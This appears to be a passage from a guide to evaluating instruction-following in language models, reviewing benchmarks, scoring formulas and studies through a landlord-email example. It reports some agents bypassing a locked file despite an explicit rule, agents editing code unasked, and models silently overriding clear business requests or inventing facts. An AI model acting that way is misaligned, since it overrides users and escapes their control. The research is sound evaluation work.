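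These are older models, such as GPT-4o, so the 0% may not apply to current ones. Shin also argues that nobody could reliably detect the problem from text alone, which seems too strong. Shin's benchmark includes files with planted errors, and a summary that misses an obvious one is a sign that the model didn't read the file properly. But most requests have no planted errors, so an evaluator who cares how the model did the task needs the log of its actions, which records each file it opened and each command it ran.

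### Matching the test to the purpose

Code checks are the right choice when another program will read the output. If that program expects JSON, an opening line such as "Sure, here it is:" can make it crash. Strict scoring catches this, but loose scoring deletes the line and passes the response. Code checks also work well for testing each new version of a model for formatting errors, because the evaluator can run thousands of them and any change in the score comes from the model's responses, not from a judge.

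Rubrics are much better than code checks for choosing a model to handle people's everyday requests, ideally with criteria that people wrote for prompts like those the model will receive. A language model can draft the criteria to save money, but it shouldn't be one of the models under test. Mehta and colleagues cite research in which the same judge was about 27 percentage points more accurate with human-written criteria than with model-written ones.

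Most requests need both kinds of check. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) automate this in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*. A language model splits a request into logical constraints, such as a required keyword, and semantic ones, such as a positive tone. It writes code to check the logical constraints, and a judge model checks the semantic ones. A solver then combines the results, so the system can handle conditions like "if you mention the lease, give its date". Su and colleagues report that this works considerably better than asking a judge model about the whole response.

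The weak point is the step that splits the request. If the language model misreads "delay the increase" as "oppose the increase", every later check uses the wrong constraint. Using a request record that a person has approved avoids this.

For the landlord email, code should count the words. It can also search for "June", but a reader or judge model has to confirm that June is when the higher rent should start, since "I've been a tenant since June" contains the word too. The other four constraints also need a reader or judge model. Developers who train on these checks should include the request to the landlord in the reward. Otherwise, the model may learn to write "Rent 8% March June. Thank you.", which contains the expected terms but doesn't ask the landlord for anything.

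## Counting the parts of a request that were missed or misread

A rubric gives one mark for each constraint, and an evaluator must then combine those marks into a measure of how much the model missed or misread. Hao and colleagues do this on their FaithQA benchmark with a formula called the Constraint Score. They tested models from 2024, so the results are now mostly of historical interest, but the method is still worth examining because most of its problems would affect any test that counts constraints.

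### What FaithQA tests

About a quarter of FaithQA's 20,068 prompts test for omissions. In the rest, Hao and colleagues removed something the model needs, to test whether it detects what is missing.

| Task | Prompts | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Factual lists | 3,000 | Name things that meet several conditions |
| Stories and poems | 2,000 | Follow several rules, such as seven words per line |
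| Evaluating a response | 3,210 | Judge a response to a question about an article, with one of the three texts missing |
| Comparing or summarising articles | 11,858 | Work with three articles, one of which is missing |

A good response to the last two tasks points out the gap, then asks for the missing text or declines to continue. GPT-4 wrote the prompts, and a language model and human experts checked that they could be answered. Because of the cost, Hao and colleagues tested the models on samples of 150 prompts for each category and difficulty level. These are the shares of perfect responses, meaning those that satisfied every constraint, for four of the seven models:

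| Model | Factual lists | Stories | Poems | Evaluating a response | Comparing articles | Summarising articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49% | 38% | 40% | 9% | 12% | 6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37% | 34% | 60% | 29% | 15% | 9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 57% | 29% | 51% | 7% | 7% | 4% |
| Mistral 7B | 20% | 8% | 7% | 23% | 22% | 11% |

The models did worst when something was missing. Hao and colleagues classified GPT-4o's failed responses to prompts with a missing article and found that it had invented the article in 81% to 95% of them, depending on the topic. When the question was missing, models often changed the task from judging how well a response answered the question to judging how well it summarised the article. Mistral 7B was the weakest model on lists, stories and poems but the best of the seven at comparing and summarising articles, so general ability doesn't seem to have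 helped models much to notice missing text.

In the factual lists, models sometimes gave an answer that broke a constraint and also stated the fact that ruled it out. One prompt asks for three European explorers who sailed around the world before the 18th century and weren't born in England or Portugal. GPT-4o's list starts with Ferdinand Magellan and mentions that he was from Portugal. Magellan also died before completing the voyage. Hao and colleagues noticed that models tend to make this kind of error when the wrong answer is famous. It still counts as a failure, but an evaluator should record that the response included the disqualifying fact, because a user who reads it at least knows to look for another explorer.

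### The Constraint Score

To calculate the score, GPT-4o lists the constraints in a request and sorts them into three groups. Places, times, subjects and actions are mandatory, qualifiers and quantities are important, and everything else, including exclusions, is optional. GPT-4o then checks whether the response satisfies each constraint.

Constraint Score = (weight of satisfied constraints ÷ weight of all constraints) × 10

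Hao and colleagues give mandatory constraints a weight of 3, important ones 2 and optional ones 1. In the landlord request, the email to the landlord, the delay and the June date are mandatory. The polite tone and the word limit are important, and the ban on mentioning a move is optional. The total weight is 3 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 14.

| Email | Weight satisfied | Constraint Score |
|---|---|---|
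| Does the job | 14 of 14 | 10 |
| Invents a job loss | 14 of 14 | 10 |
| Mentions a possible move | 13 of 14 | 9.3 |
| Runs to 130 words | 12 of 14 | 8.6 |
| Leaves out June | 11 of 14 | 7.9 |
| Argues against the increase | 8 of 14 | 5.7 |

Hao and colleagues treat a score of 9 or more as strong adherence to the request. By that standard, an email that tells the landlord about the move shows strong adherence, and it scores higher than an email that is ten words too long. The invented job loss does not lower the score, as would be the case in any test that counts only constraints.

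Changing the weights helps a little. If the evaluator treats the ban on mentioning a move as mandatory, the total weight rises to 16 and the email that breaks it scores 13/16, or 8.1 out of 10. The score is still high because the email meets the other five constraints. No weighted average will fully reflect a failure that makes the email unusable, which is another reason to report serious failures separately.

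The weights also fail to offset differences in how often each type of constraint occurs, although Hao and colleagues chose them partly for that purpose. Mandatory constraints are already the most common, at two to six per request, and giving them the highest weight makes them dominate even more.

Average scores can also hide failures. When GPT-4o was asked to summarise three articles but given only two, just 6% of its responses were perfect, yet its average score was 7.6. A response that invents the third article can presumably still satisfy most of the constraints about the other two.

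To validate the score, paid students rated 1,000 responses. The mean squared error was 0.50 for the Constraint Score and 4.72 for a judge model that gave each response a single overall score. That means the Constraint Score was typically off by about 0.7 points and the overall score by about 2.2. However, the students had to calculate a Constraint Score as well, so they too would have given 9.3 to the email that mentions the move. Their ratings are good evidence that GPT-4o can apply the formula, but not that the formula measures what users care about. (GPT-4o was also one of the models under test, though the ranking of models was similar when Claude 3 did the judging.)

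### Two claims that don't fit the results

Hao and colleagues report that the share of perfect responses to factual questions "consistently declines" as the number of constraints grows. They compared easy prompts, with up to four constraints, and hard prompts, with five or more, for seven models and three topics. The share fell in 16 of these 21 comparisons and rose in five. Two of the rises were only one percentage point, but Llama 3 70B's share rose from 48% to 66% on questions about culture, which is too large a change to attribute to chance with samples of 150.

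The share of perfect responses is also a poor way to test this claim. Like any all-or-nothing score, it should fall as constraints are added even if the model is equally good at each one. The average Constraint Score doesn't have this problem, and it usually fell as constraints were added. On stories it fell for all seven models (GPT-4o went from 8.4 to 7.6), while on poems it fell for four and rose slightly for three.

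The other claim is that fact-checking becomes less useful as models get larger, because larger models' failures contain fewer factual errors. For the factual lists, Hao and colleagues published the percentage of failed responses that were factually accurate:

| Model | Failed responses that were factually accurate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30–64% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47–85% |
| Llama 3 70B | 63–87% |
| Llama 3 8B | 84–98% |

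The ranges cover three topics at two levels of difficulty. In all six combinations, the larger model of each pair had a lower percentage than the smaller one. That would mean fact-checking catches more of the larger models' failures, contrary to the claim.

The column may be mislabelled and actually give the percentage of failures that were *inaccurate*, in which case the claim would fit the numbers. Under either reading, at least 30% of GPT-4o's failures in every group contained no factual error. This matters more to an evaluator than the trend with size, because a fact-checker would have passed all of those responses.

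### Filling a slot with the wrong thing

The Constraint Score doesn't distinguish omissions from misreadings. An email that asks for a delay until July gets 7.9, the same as an email with no date, although the wrong date could cause more trouble. Peng (2026), in *Dimension-Level Intent Fidelity Evaluation for Large Language Models*, separates two things that a single mark combines. Structural recovery is whether the response puts anything in the slot that the user's requirement created. Intent fidelity is whether it puts in what the user specified. Scoring both tells an evaluator which error occurred:

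| Email | Gives a new date | Gives the right date | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No date | No | No | Omission |
| "until July" | Yes | No | Misreading |
| "until June" | Yes | Yes | None |

Peng wrote 30 tasks in travel planning, business analysis and technical documentation. Each prompt specified eight things, such as the audience, the location and the method, and Peng made shortened versions by deleting one of them at a time. Six models received the complete and shortened prompts in Chinese, and three of those models also received them in English and Japanese, for a total of 2,880 outputs. A judge model, DeepSeek-V3, gave each output an overall score from 1 to 5 and a fidelity score from 0 to 1, based on the complete prompt.

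Among outputs that had both scores, 25.7% of the Chinese ones and 58.6% of the English ones received full marks overall but less than 0.8 for fidelity. One business analysis got 5 out of 5 without using either of the two analytical methods named in the complete prompt.

This is a good reason not to rely on a single overall score, but it doesn't show how often models misread requests. Seven of the eight versions of each prompt left something out, and Peng still scored the output on the missing part. A model that has to choose an audience because the prompt doesn't specify one is guessing rather than misreading the request. The judge may also have been unable to tell what was missing, since it gave the overall score before it received more information.

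The published tests seem to contradict Peng's conclusion that models usually restore a missing slot but rarely fill it with the right content. In Chinese, the prediction that deleting a part would lower structural coverage held in 83% of cases, while the same prediction for fidelity held in only 17%. If models usually restored the slot, the first figure should be low.

Two people also rated 60 of the outputs. They gave an average of 3.1 out of 5 to the 25 outputs that had full marks from the judge but low fidelity. But they gave only 3.9 to outputs with full marks and *high* fidelity, so more than half of their gap with the judge on those 25 came from their stricter scoring in general. The two raters' overall scores agreed with each other no better than chance (kappa of 0.006), though they agreed more on the separate parts. Peng invented the prompt format used in the study and co-founded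 a company that makes software for it.

An evaluator can still apply the distinction to complete requests, where the model has seen every requirement and a wrong value is an error.

### Answering a more familiar question

One common misreading is to answer a well-known question that the request resembles. For example, a response may name Magellan, a typical answer to questions about early voyages around the world, when the user asked a different question about those voyages.

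*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim et al., 2025) tested this with 84 altered maths problems and 80 altered puzzles. One is based on the classic problem in which a breeding pair of rabbits multiplies according to the Fibonacci sequence. In the altered version, the rabbits are permanently infertile, so their number never changes. A reasoning model took "permanently" to mean "temporarily" and gave the Fibonacci answer. Another prompt included a statement that the problem was not the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. The model treated this as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

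Jang and colleagues compared pairs of models with and without training or settings for long reasoning. These are the shares of puzzles that some of them solved:

| Model | Without long reasoning | With long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7% | 37.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% | 65.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 54.0% | 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 30.2% | 38.4% |

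Long reasoning made a big difference to Claude and Qwen3-32B but hardly any to Gemini. QwQ-32B did better than the model it was paired with. The 80 puzzles are variations on only ten, so a model that gets stuck on one or two of those ten can lose a lot of points.

The models often interpreted a condition correctly and then overrode it. Jang and colleagues used a judge model to check whether the start of each response showed a correct reading of the altered condition. Among the attempts that passed this check, Qwen3-32B solved 74.3% of the puzzles without long reasoning and 38.3% with it.

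Sometimes the models tried one interpretation after another until they reached the familiar problem. In other cases they assumed that the user had made a mistake, or ignored part of the instructions. Assuming a mistake can be reasonable, since infertile rabbits in a breeding puzzle do look like a slip. But the model should still answer the question as written and mention the suspected mistake, so that the user can correct either the question or the model.

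Cutting the reasoning short isn't a good solution. A tight limit raised Qwen3-32B's score on altered problems from the AIME, an American maths competition, from 29.6% to 51.5%, but lowered its score on the original problems from 72.8% to 28.7%. Telling the model that the prompt contained no typos worked better. The best of three such hints raised the score on altered problems to 42.7% without lowering it on the originals.

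#### Reasoning models and formatting instructions

Unlike the altered puzzles, *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the problems unchanged and adds instructions about the response. Its benchmark, MathIF, has 420 maths prompts, each with one to three constraints checked by code, such as "use no commas" or "finish with this exact phrase". The best of 23 reasoning models, Qwen3-14B, followed every constraint in only 50.7% of prompts. The larger Qwen3-32B did so in 43.8%.

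Fu and colleagues found that training models to reason tended to make them worse at following such instructions, especially when their reasoning was long. They suggest that long reasoning puts too much text between the instruction and the final answer. As with the altered problems, shortening the reasoning helped models follow the instructions but made their mathematics worse.

The constraints also made most models worse at maths. For example, one eight-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 solved 59.8% of the problems without constraints and 36.4% with them. Some of that drop may come from the scoring, since the final answer has to match the reference exactly and some constraints require unusual formatting. All 23 models tested were open and had at most about 70 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the leading models of 2026.

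### The car wash question

In February 2026, a question about a car wash spread on social media. The user wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks, "Should I walk or drive?" According to *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking. The request implies an unstated constraint that the car has to be at the car wash. Walking would be sensible advice if the user only needed to travel 50 metres.

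Wunderlich reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that only five of the 53 models chose driving in all ten attempts. The test comes from Opper, a company that sells access to models, but it includes a useful human comparison. When 10,000 people answered the same question by choosing "drive" or "walk", 71.5% chose "drive". So we shouldn't assume that people would score 100% on a benchmark of questions like this.

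A correct choice doesn't prove that the model understood the question. Sonar Pro, a Perplexity model, sometimes recommended driving on the grounds that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them causes more pollution than driving 50 metres. A test that scores only the final choice would mark this as correct.

#### Testing with and without the constraint

Li and colleagues deal with lucky answers by asking each question in two versions. In one, the hidden constraint applies. In the other, a small edit removes it, for instance because the user is going to the car wash to buy a gift card. A model that has learned to say "drive" whenever it reads "car wash" will get the second version wrong. They call the result selectivity:

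selectivity = *p*(applies) − *p*(removed)

Here *p* is how often the model chooses the option the constraint would require, such as driving. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always says "drive" scores 0.

Their benchmark, CORE-100, has 100 such pairs. Five people judged every version of each question, and Li and colleagues kept only those with a clear preferred answer. These are the results for some of the ten models, which the researchers tested in July 2026:

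| | Chose the constrained option when the constraint applied | Chose it when the constraint was removed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |

Claude Opus 4.6 would rank first of the ten models on the first column alone. It falls to fourth when the other versions are included, because it also applied constraints that weren't there. The human figures make human performance look somewhat better than it is, since the same people's ratings decided which questions to keep.

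The models still had trouble with questions like the original, where an object has to be at the destination. GPT-5.4 chose correctly in only 47% of its attempts. When the user wanted new tyres fitted at a shop across the street, the ten models recommended taking the car 46% of the time on average.

The same approach works for the landlord request. An evaluator can change "delay it until June" to "bring it forward to February" and leave the rest unchanged. Few tenants would want the earlier date, but one whose employer pays the rent until spring might. If the model writes a request for a delay in both versions, it got the first one right only because tenants usually want a delay.

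Each version needs its own request record. When Li and colleagues gave a judge model the hidden constraint from the first version, the model wrongly rejected 95 of 96 correct answers to the second version.

#### Noticing the problem and carrying on

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents SaliTrap, a benchmark of 1,145 requests involving plans that can't work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or paying with a photograph of banknotes. The requests include numbers that could prompt a model to calculate an answer. To pass, a response must identify the problem and must not provide a plan that ignores it.

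Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, passed 54.8%, the best result of 12 models. GPT-5.5 passed 45.5% and MiniMax-M2.7 only 8.8%. Wu and colleagues revised the requests until a strong model failed on them, so these results don't show how often models fail in everyday use. Models avoided the trap less often when a request contained more numbers.

In many failures, the model mentioned the problem and then did the task anyway, much as GPT-4o did with Magellan. GPT-5.5 did this on 21.7% of the requests and GLM-5.1 on 44.0%. When GLM-5.1 recognised the trap, it still complied about 56% of the time. Wu and colleagues report that it complied 86.2% of the time "even after explicitly recognizing the trap", but their percentage leaves out the cases where it recognised the trap and refused.

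Wu and colleagues took the cases where four of the models had detected the problem but complied, and asked about the underlying fact, such as whether slotted spoons leak, without the surrounding task. The models answered correctly more than 90% of the time, so they evidently had the relevant knowledge in most cases. An evaluator can use such a follow-up question to check whether a failure comes from missing knowledge or from how the model handled the request.

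As with XYBench, a model that objected to everything would do very well, so SaliTrap needs matching requests that do work, as CORE-100 has.

### Whether a better prompt solves the problem

Several researchers have tried to fix these errors by changing the prompt. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car wash question 20 times under each of six conditions. With no extra instructions, it never recommended driving. When Jo gave it details about the user, including the car's model and where it was parked, it got 30% right. It did better, getting 85% right, when Jo gave it no details about the user but told it to set out the situation and the task before answering.

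Such gains can disappear in a real product. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) describes a follow-up with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in which the same instructions worked in all 100 trials on their own. But when the researchers placed them inside two long prompts like those companies use in their products, the model recommended driving in none of 20 trials with one prompt and six of 20 with the other. It also mentioned that the car had to be there in only two of those six.

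A prompt can also make a model more cautious without improving its understanding. Li and colleagues tried three kinds of instruction on four models, and selectivity reliably improved in only one of the 12 combinations. Asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions first made no real difference when a hidden constraint applied, but the model applied constraints that weren't there about five percentage points more often. Telling DeepSeek R1 to imagine that the most prominent thing in the request was unavailable lowered its selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53, even though its score on questions with a real constraint barely changed.

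Before adopting a new prompt, an evaluator should test it on both versions of each question, inside the full system prompt the product will use.

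## Counting assumptions and content that nobody requested

An evaluator using a checklist of constraints checks the response against each constraint, and need not look at sentences that no constraint covers, such as the invented job loss. Adding an item such as "gives no reason the user did not supply" helps only a little, because a model could just as easily invent a phone call or an earlier agreement with the landlord. To find additions that nobody predicted, the evaluator has to go through the response and check each statement against the request.

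### Marking every unit of the response

The first step is to split the response into units. A workable unit is the smallest piece someone could delete without breaking the rest. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) uses a similar rule for code, splitting each change into blocks that can be undone separately.

The evaluator then compares each unit with the request record and gives it one of four marks:

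- Requested: the unit does something the user asked for.
- Implied: the user didn't ask for it, but the task needs it or convention calls for it.
- Useful and flagged: it helps with the user's goal, and the response clearly presents it as a suggestion, separate from the requested work.
- Unrequested: anything else.

Here are the marks for the job-loss email:

| Unit | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
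| "Hello" | Implied | Emails usually open with a greeting |
| "I'm writing about the 8% rent increase due in March." | Implied | The landlord needs to know what the email is about, and the user supplied the facts |
| "I lost my job last month." | Unrequested | The user never mentioned a job |
| "Would you be willing to delay the increase until June?" | Requested | This is the main request |
| "I would be very grateful." | Implied | The user asked for a polite email |

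One of the five units (20%) is unrequested. The share is 25% if the evaluator leaves out the greeting, and 19% (6 of 32) if the evaluator counts words instead of units. Any of these measures is acceptable if the evaluator uses the same rule for every model.

Padding lowers the share. Three more polite sentences would bring it down to one unit in eight, but the landlord would still read about a job loss that never happened. So the evaluator should also report the number of unrequested units per response.

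Deciding what is implied takes the most judgement. A good start is to delete the unit and check whether the response still does its job. "I would be very grateful" would fail that test because the response works without it, but nobody would object to it. In programming, an agent may find that it can't make the requested change without editing a file outside the scope it was given. *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance* (2026) discusses whether the agent should then stop, ask for permission, or go ahead and record its reason. The edit is implied whichever it does, but a user who set the limit on purpose would probably want to be asked.

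A note below the email could count as useful and flagged: "I haven't given a reason for the delay. If you have one, you could add it after the first sentence."

A model's list of its own additions may be unreliable, even though asking for one saves work. When Goel and colleagues had agents review their own code changes, the agents found only 36% of the unneeded code, and about a third of what they flagged was needed.

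### Four kinds of addition

A count of unrequested units treats a made-up fact and a superfluous tip as equals, so it helps to sort them by kind.

| Kind | Example for the landlord request | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed fact | "I lost my job last month." | May put a false statement in the user's mouth |
| Assumed preference | "I'd rather discuss this by phone." | Often harmless, but can commit the user to something |
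| Extra material | Two more drafts and a guide to negotiating rent | Takes time to read, and is sometimes welcome |
| Silent change | "Would you delay it until June, or at least until April?" | Gives the user something other than what they asked for, without telling them |

Assumed facts do the most harm in text that the user will send under their own name. A placeholder such as "[reason, if you want to give one]" avoids the problem because the user can see that something is missing.

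Some assumed preferences are unavoidable. The user didn't choose between "Hello" and "Dear", but the email has to begin somehow. An evaluator should mark a preference as unrequested only if the model could have avoided assuming it, as it could with the phone call.

Of the kinds of unrequested content, extra material is the most likely to help. A second draft in a warmer tone might suit the landlord better, and the user can easily ignore it if it comes after the first, though ten drafts would be a nuisance.

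Silent changes can be hard to spot because they often satisfy the checklist. The example in the table asks for a delay and names June, but it also invites the landlord to offer April. When a silent change replaces a constraint, as in "please leave the rent as it is", it's also a misreading, and the evaluator should count it only once. The evaluator can't tell from the response alone whether the model misunderstood the request or overrode it.

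### When the details arrive gradually

A model has more to assume when the user hasn't given all the details. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how well models cope with this. They took 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks, covering six tasks such as writing code and solving maths problems, and split each into pieces. One problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. A model that answers before the user mentions melting will probably say three hours, when the correct answer is five.

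GPT-4o-mini simulated the user and revealed at most one piece per message. The researchers tested 15 models, ten times per instruction, under three conditions: the original instruction, all the pieces in one message, and the pieces spread over a conversation.

Scores were 39% lower on average in the conversations than with the original instructions, a relative drop that would take a score of 90 to about 55. With all the pieces in one message, models kept 95% of their original performance, so the rewording did little damage. The drop varied a lot by task. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 97.4 to 68.1 on writing code, but from 97.8 to 36.3 on writing commands for other software.

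Most of the drop in scores came from inconsistency. The models' scores in their best runs fell by only 16%, while the gap between their best and worst runs on the same instruction more than doubled. An evaluator who runs each conversation once could therefore get a very misleading result.

According to Laban and Hayashi, early assumptions are a large part of the explanation. Models often proposed a complete solution before they had the details, filled the gaps with guesses, and then relied on that solution after the user supplied the real details. Longer responses tended to contain more assumptions, which may have made it harder for the models to distinguish the user's requirements from those in their own earlier text.

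The best evidence for this comes from a follow-up in which the user repeated every detail in a final message. GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6, still well below the 90.9 it scored when it received the same details in one message at the start. It had all the information by the end in both cases, so the earlier exchanges, including its own failed attempts, probably lowered its score.

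The simulated users always supplied every detail eventually, which real users may not do. But real users rarely split a request into so many pieces. This difference may not matter much, because GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini already became much less reliable when the researchers split instructions into just two pieces.

The models in that study are old now, but *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) reports that even frontier models still do worse when details arrive gradually. The researchers trained small models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, to respond in a conversation as they would to a complete request, and these models reached 92–100% of their single-message performance. The training used no stronger model as a teacher, so the small models must already have had most of the ability they needed. This fits the argument in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn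 Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) that the problem is a failure to work out what the user intends, not a lack of capability.

An evaluator can run the same test with the landlord request. The user starts with "Help me write to my landlord about a rent increase" and gives the delay, the date and the other constraints in later messages. The evaluator marks the units of the final email against the full request record. If the model wrote in the first draft that the user couldn't afford the increase, and the final email still includes that claim, the model has kept an early assumption.

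### Asking instead of assuming

A model that lacks a detail can also ask for it. QuestBench gives models problems that each lack one necessary fact and tests whether they can choose, from several options, the question that would supply it. Models did very well on school maths but chose correctly only 40–50% of the time on logic and planning problems. They often chose the wrong question even when they could solve the complete version of the problem.

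QuestBench's list of options shows the model that something is missing. A user who forgets a detail doesn't provide such a list, so QuestBench measures whether a model can pick a good question, but not whether it would think to ask one.

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) presents Rifts, a benchmark that covers more of the problem. Grounding is the work people do in a conversation to make sure they understand each other, such as clarifying a request or repairing a misunderstanding. Rifts has 1,740 tasks in four groups of nearly equal size, including 439 tasks that call for disambiguation and 432 that need no grounding. The tasks that need no grounding are valuable because a model that asks about everything should do badly on them.

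The same study used GPT-4o-mini to label what people and models were doing at each point in a conversation. On 30 test conversations, its average F1 score over seven labels was 0.75. For "clarify" it was 0.67, but the test included only seven examples, so small differences in how often models ask for clarification deserve little weight.

Models don't ask often enough when a prompt is inadequate. Gupta's *A Cross-Model Study of Over-Compliance in Large Language Models* tested four models on 400 prompts that were vague, ambiguous, contradictory or nonsensical. The models wrote a substantive answer instead of asking, declining or deferring, as they should have, in 58.0% to 98.8% of cases. An instruction about clarification reduced the rate only for GPT-4.1-mini.

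Some of those answers may have been reasonable. A reply that states its assumption, gives an answer and invites a correction can be more useful than a clarifying question. Whether such a reply counts as over-compliance depends on the definition, so Gupta reports results under a broad and a strict one, and finds over-compliance widespread under both.

Gupta's first analysis also seemed to show that Claude Haiku 4.5 got stuck refusing one ambiguous prompt after another. The pattern came from running the prompts in sequence and disappeared when each prompt had its own session. Anyone counting assumptions should also use a new session for each prompt, because a model may otherwise carry over facts from the previous user.

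Omitting a detail is sometimes better than assuming it or asking for it. If a user forgets to attach an article, as in FaithQA's missing-input tasks, the model has to ask for it. But the landlord email works well without a reason for the delay, so the model can leave the reason out. Asking "Why do you want to delay the increase?" would make the user send an extra message for very little benefit.

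### Changes nobody asked a coding agent to make

Unrequested additions are easier to detect in code than in an email, because an evaluator can remove a unit of code and see what breaks. Goel and colleagues did this with 7,660 patches (sets of changes to existing code) that 18 models wrote for two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and DeepSWE. All the patches had passed the tests for their task. The researchers undid one unit at a time and reran the tests. If the patch still passed, they counted the unit as unneeded.

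On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developer who solved the same problem. Of the extra edits, 61% were to tests and 13% to documentation. The added tests were fairly good. When the researchers planted bugs in the code, the agents' new or strengthened tests caught an additional 5% of them that the benchmark's own tests had missed. Many programmers would welcome such unrequested additions if they didn't mind reviewing them.

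On average, 11% of the code units in a patch were unneeded, and 89% of the unneeded units changed how the program behaved, for example by hiding an error that it used to report. The agents wrote most of the unneeded units as part of the solution, and very few were left over from debugging.

Developers did no better by this measure, with about 14% of their code units unneeded. On DeepSWE, which has longer tasks, the figures were about 20% for agents and 21% for developers. So the agents' code was not unusually bloated, although developers presumably had some reason for the extra code they wrote.

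A unit counts as "unneeded" here if removing it doesn't change the test results. Tests don't cover everything, so an "unneeded" unit may be exactly what the user asked for. Goel and colleagues therefore treat the share of unneeded units as an upper limit on the true excess. They also ran a second check, on the program's behaviour, in which the agents did worse than the developers. But that check used the developer's patch as the reference, which was bound to favour developers.

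Success rates don't show how many assumptions a model makes or how much unrequested content it adds. On SWE-bench Verified, the number of tasks a model solved was almost unrelated to how much unneeded code it left, while on DeepSWE, the models that solved more tasks tended to leave more.

#### How an extra edit breaks a working patch

*Adversarial Review*, a 2026 paper on having models criticise each other's code, describes a case where additions ruined a correct solution. The task was to add one option to a program that writes tables. Working alone, a model did it in 24 lines and passed the tests. In the version with a reviewer, the model was asked what would happen if the user called the reading function separately, a case nobody had mentioned. The model then added a new reading function and removed an existing setting. The patch grew to 32 lines and failed the tests.

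#### Questions that an agent treats as orders

An agent can also change code when the user wanted only an explanation. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took 100 real programming sessions, cut each one partway through and had another model continue as the user. In one version of the test, the simulated user asked only "how" and "why" questions, such as "why is this slow?", and any action beyond reading files counted against the agent. Of the three models tested, Kimi K3 treated the questions as instructions most often, about twice as often as the second-highest model.

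Some of those verdicts are debatable, because "Why is this slow?" can be an indirect request for faster code, just as "Can you tell me what time it is?" is a request for the time. But an agent that explains the cause and offers to fix it helps both users who want faster code and users who only want an explanation, while an agent that starts editing helps only the first group.

A clearer failure came in a version where a file the agent needed to edit was locked. All three models sometimes bypassed the lock. When Lim and Neo added an explicit rule against bypassing it, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra stopped completely, but Kimi K3 did not.

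The wording of a prompt can greatly affect how often an agent takes unrequested actions. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a test with 500 scenarios in which agents could do harmless tasks with or without taking extra actions. Claude Code took unrequested actions in 0.0% of runs when the prompt said what it was authorised to do, and in 17.1% without that statement. The survey suggests that the agent was reacting to the statement instead of working out the limits from the task. Either way, a benchmark that states the limits in every prompt will make agents look more restrained than they are with ordinary users, who seldom state them.

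### Silent overrides in business documents

*I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026), the largest recent test of silent changes, gave 15 models 145 lawful, clear business requests. The requests came from 12 areas and included writing an HR policy and drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated. A model could follow the request, or suggest changes if it kept them clearly separate from the draft. Weakening or altering the instructions without saying so counted as a silent override.

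Claude Opus 5.5 overrode 42.8% of the requests and Claude Fable 5.2 overrode 29.7%, compared with 5.8% for the other 13 models combined. Excluding Gemini 4 Neon (13.8%) and GPT-6.2 Sol (12.4%), the remaining 11 models average about 4.5%. All the models received the same requests, and the gap between the top two and the rest is far too large to be due to chance.

AlShikh also gives higher "complete-case" rates for the two Claude models. The main rates divide the overrides by all 145 requests, so a request with no usable result counts as if the model had followed it. The complete-case rates leave those requests out. The percentages correspond to about 11 missing results for Opus and 25 for Fable.

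| Model | Overrides | Share of all 145 requests | Share of usable results | Share if every missing result was an override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62 | 42.8% | 46.3% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 43 | 29.7% | 35.8% | 47% |

The last column is an unlikely worst case, but so many results are missing for Fable that it's hard to be sure how much better it is than Opus. It also matters why they are missing, because a technical error isn't evidence about the model, and a model that refuses openly at least lets the user know it hasn't answered.

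Waseem AlShikh co-founded Writer, which competes with Anthropic in selling AI models and tools to businesses. This doesn't justify dismissing the results, but it would be good to have a second group mark the same responses without knowing which model wrote them. The rates depend heavily on what the judge counts as an override.

#### Whether an override can be justified

The gap was widest in law, human resources, healthcare and finance. In legal work, the two Claude models overrode 70.8% of requests and the other models 19.9%. A careful professional in these fields would often change what a client asked for. Suppose a manager wants a dismissal policy with no notice period, and the model adds "except where the law requires notice". Many lawyers would routinely add those words, and an evaluator could fairly mark them as implied.

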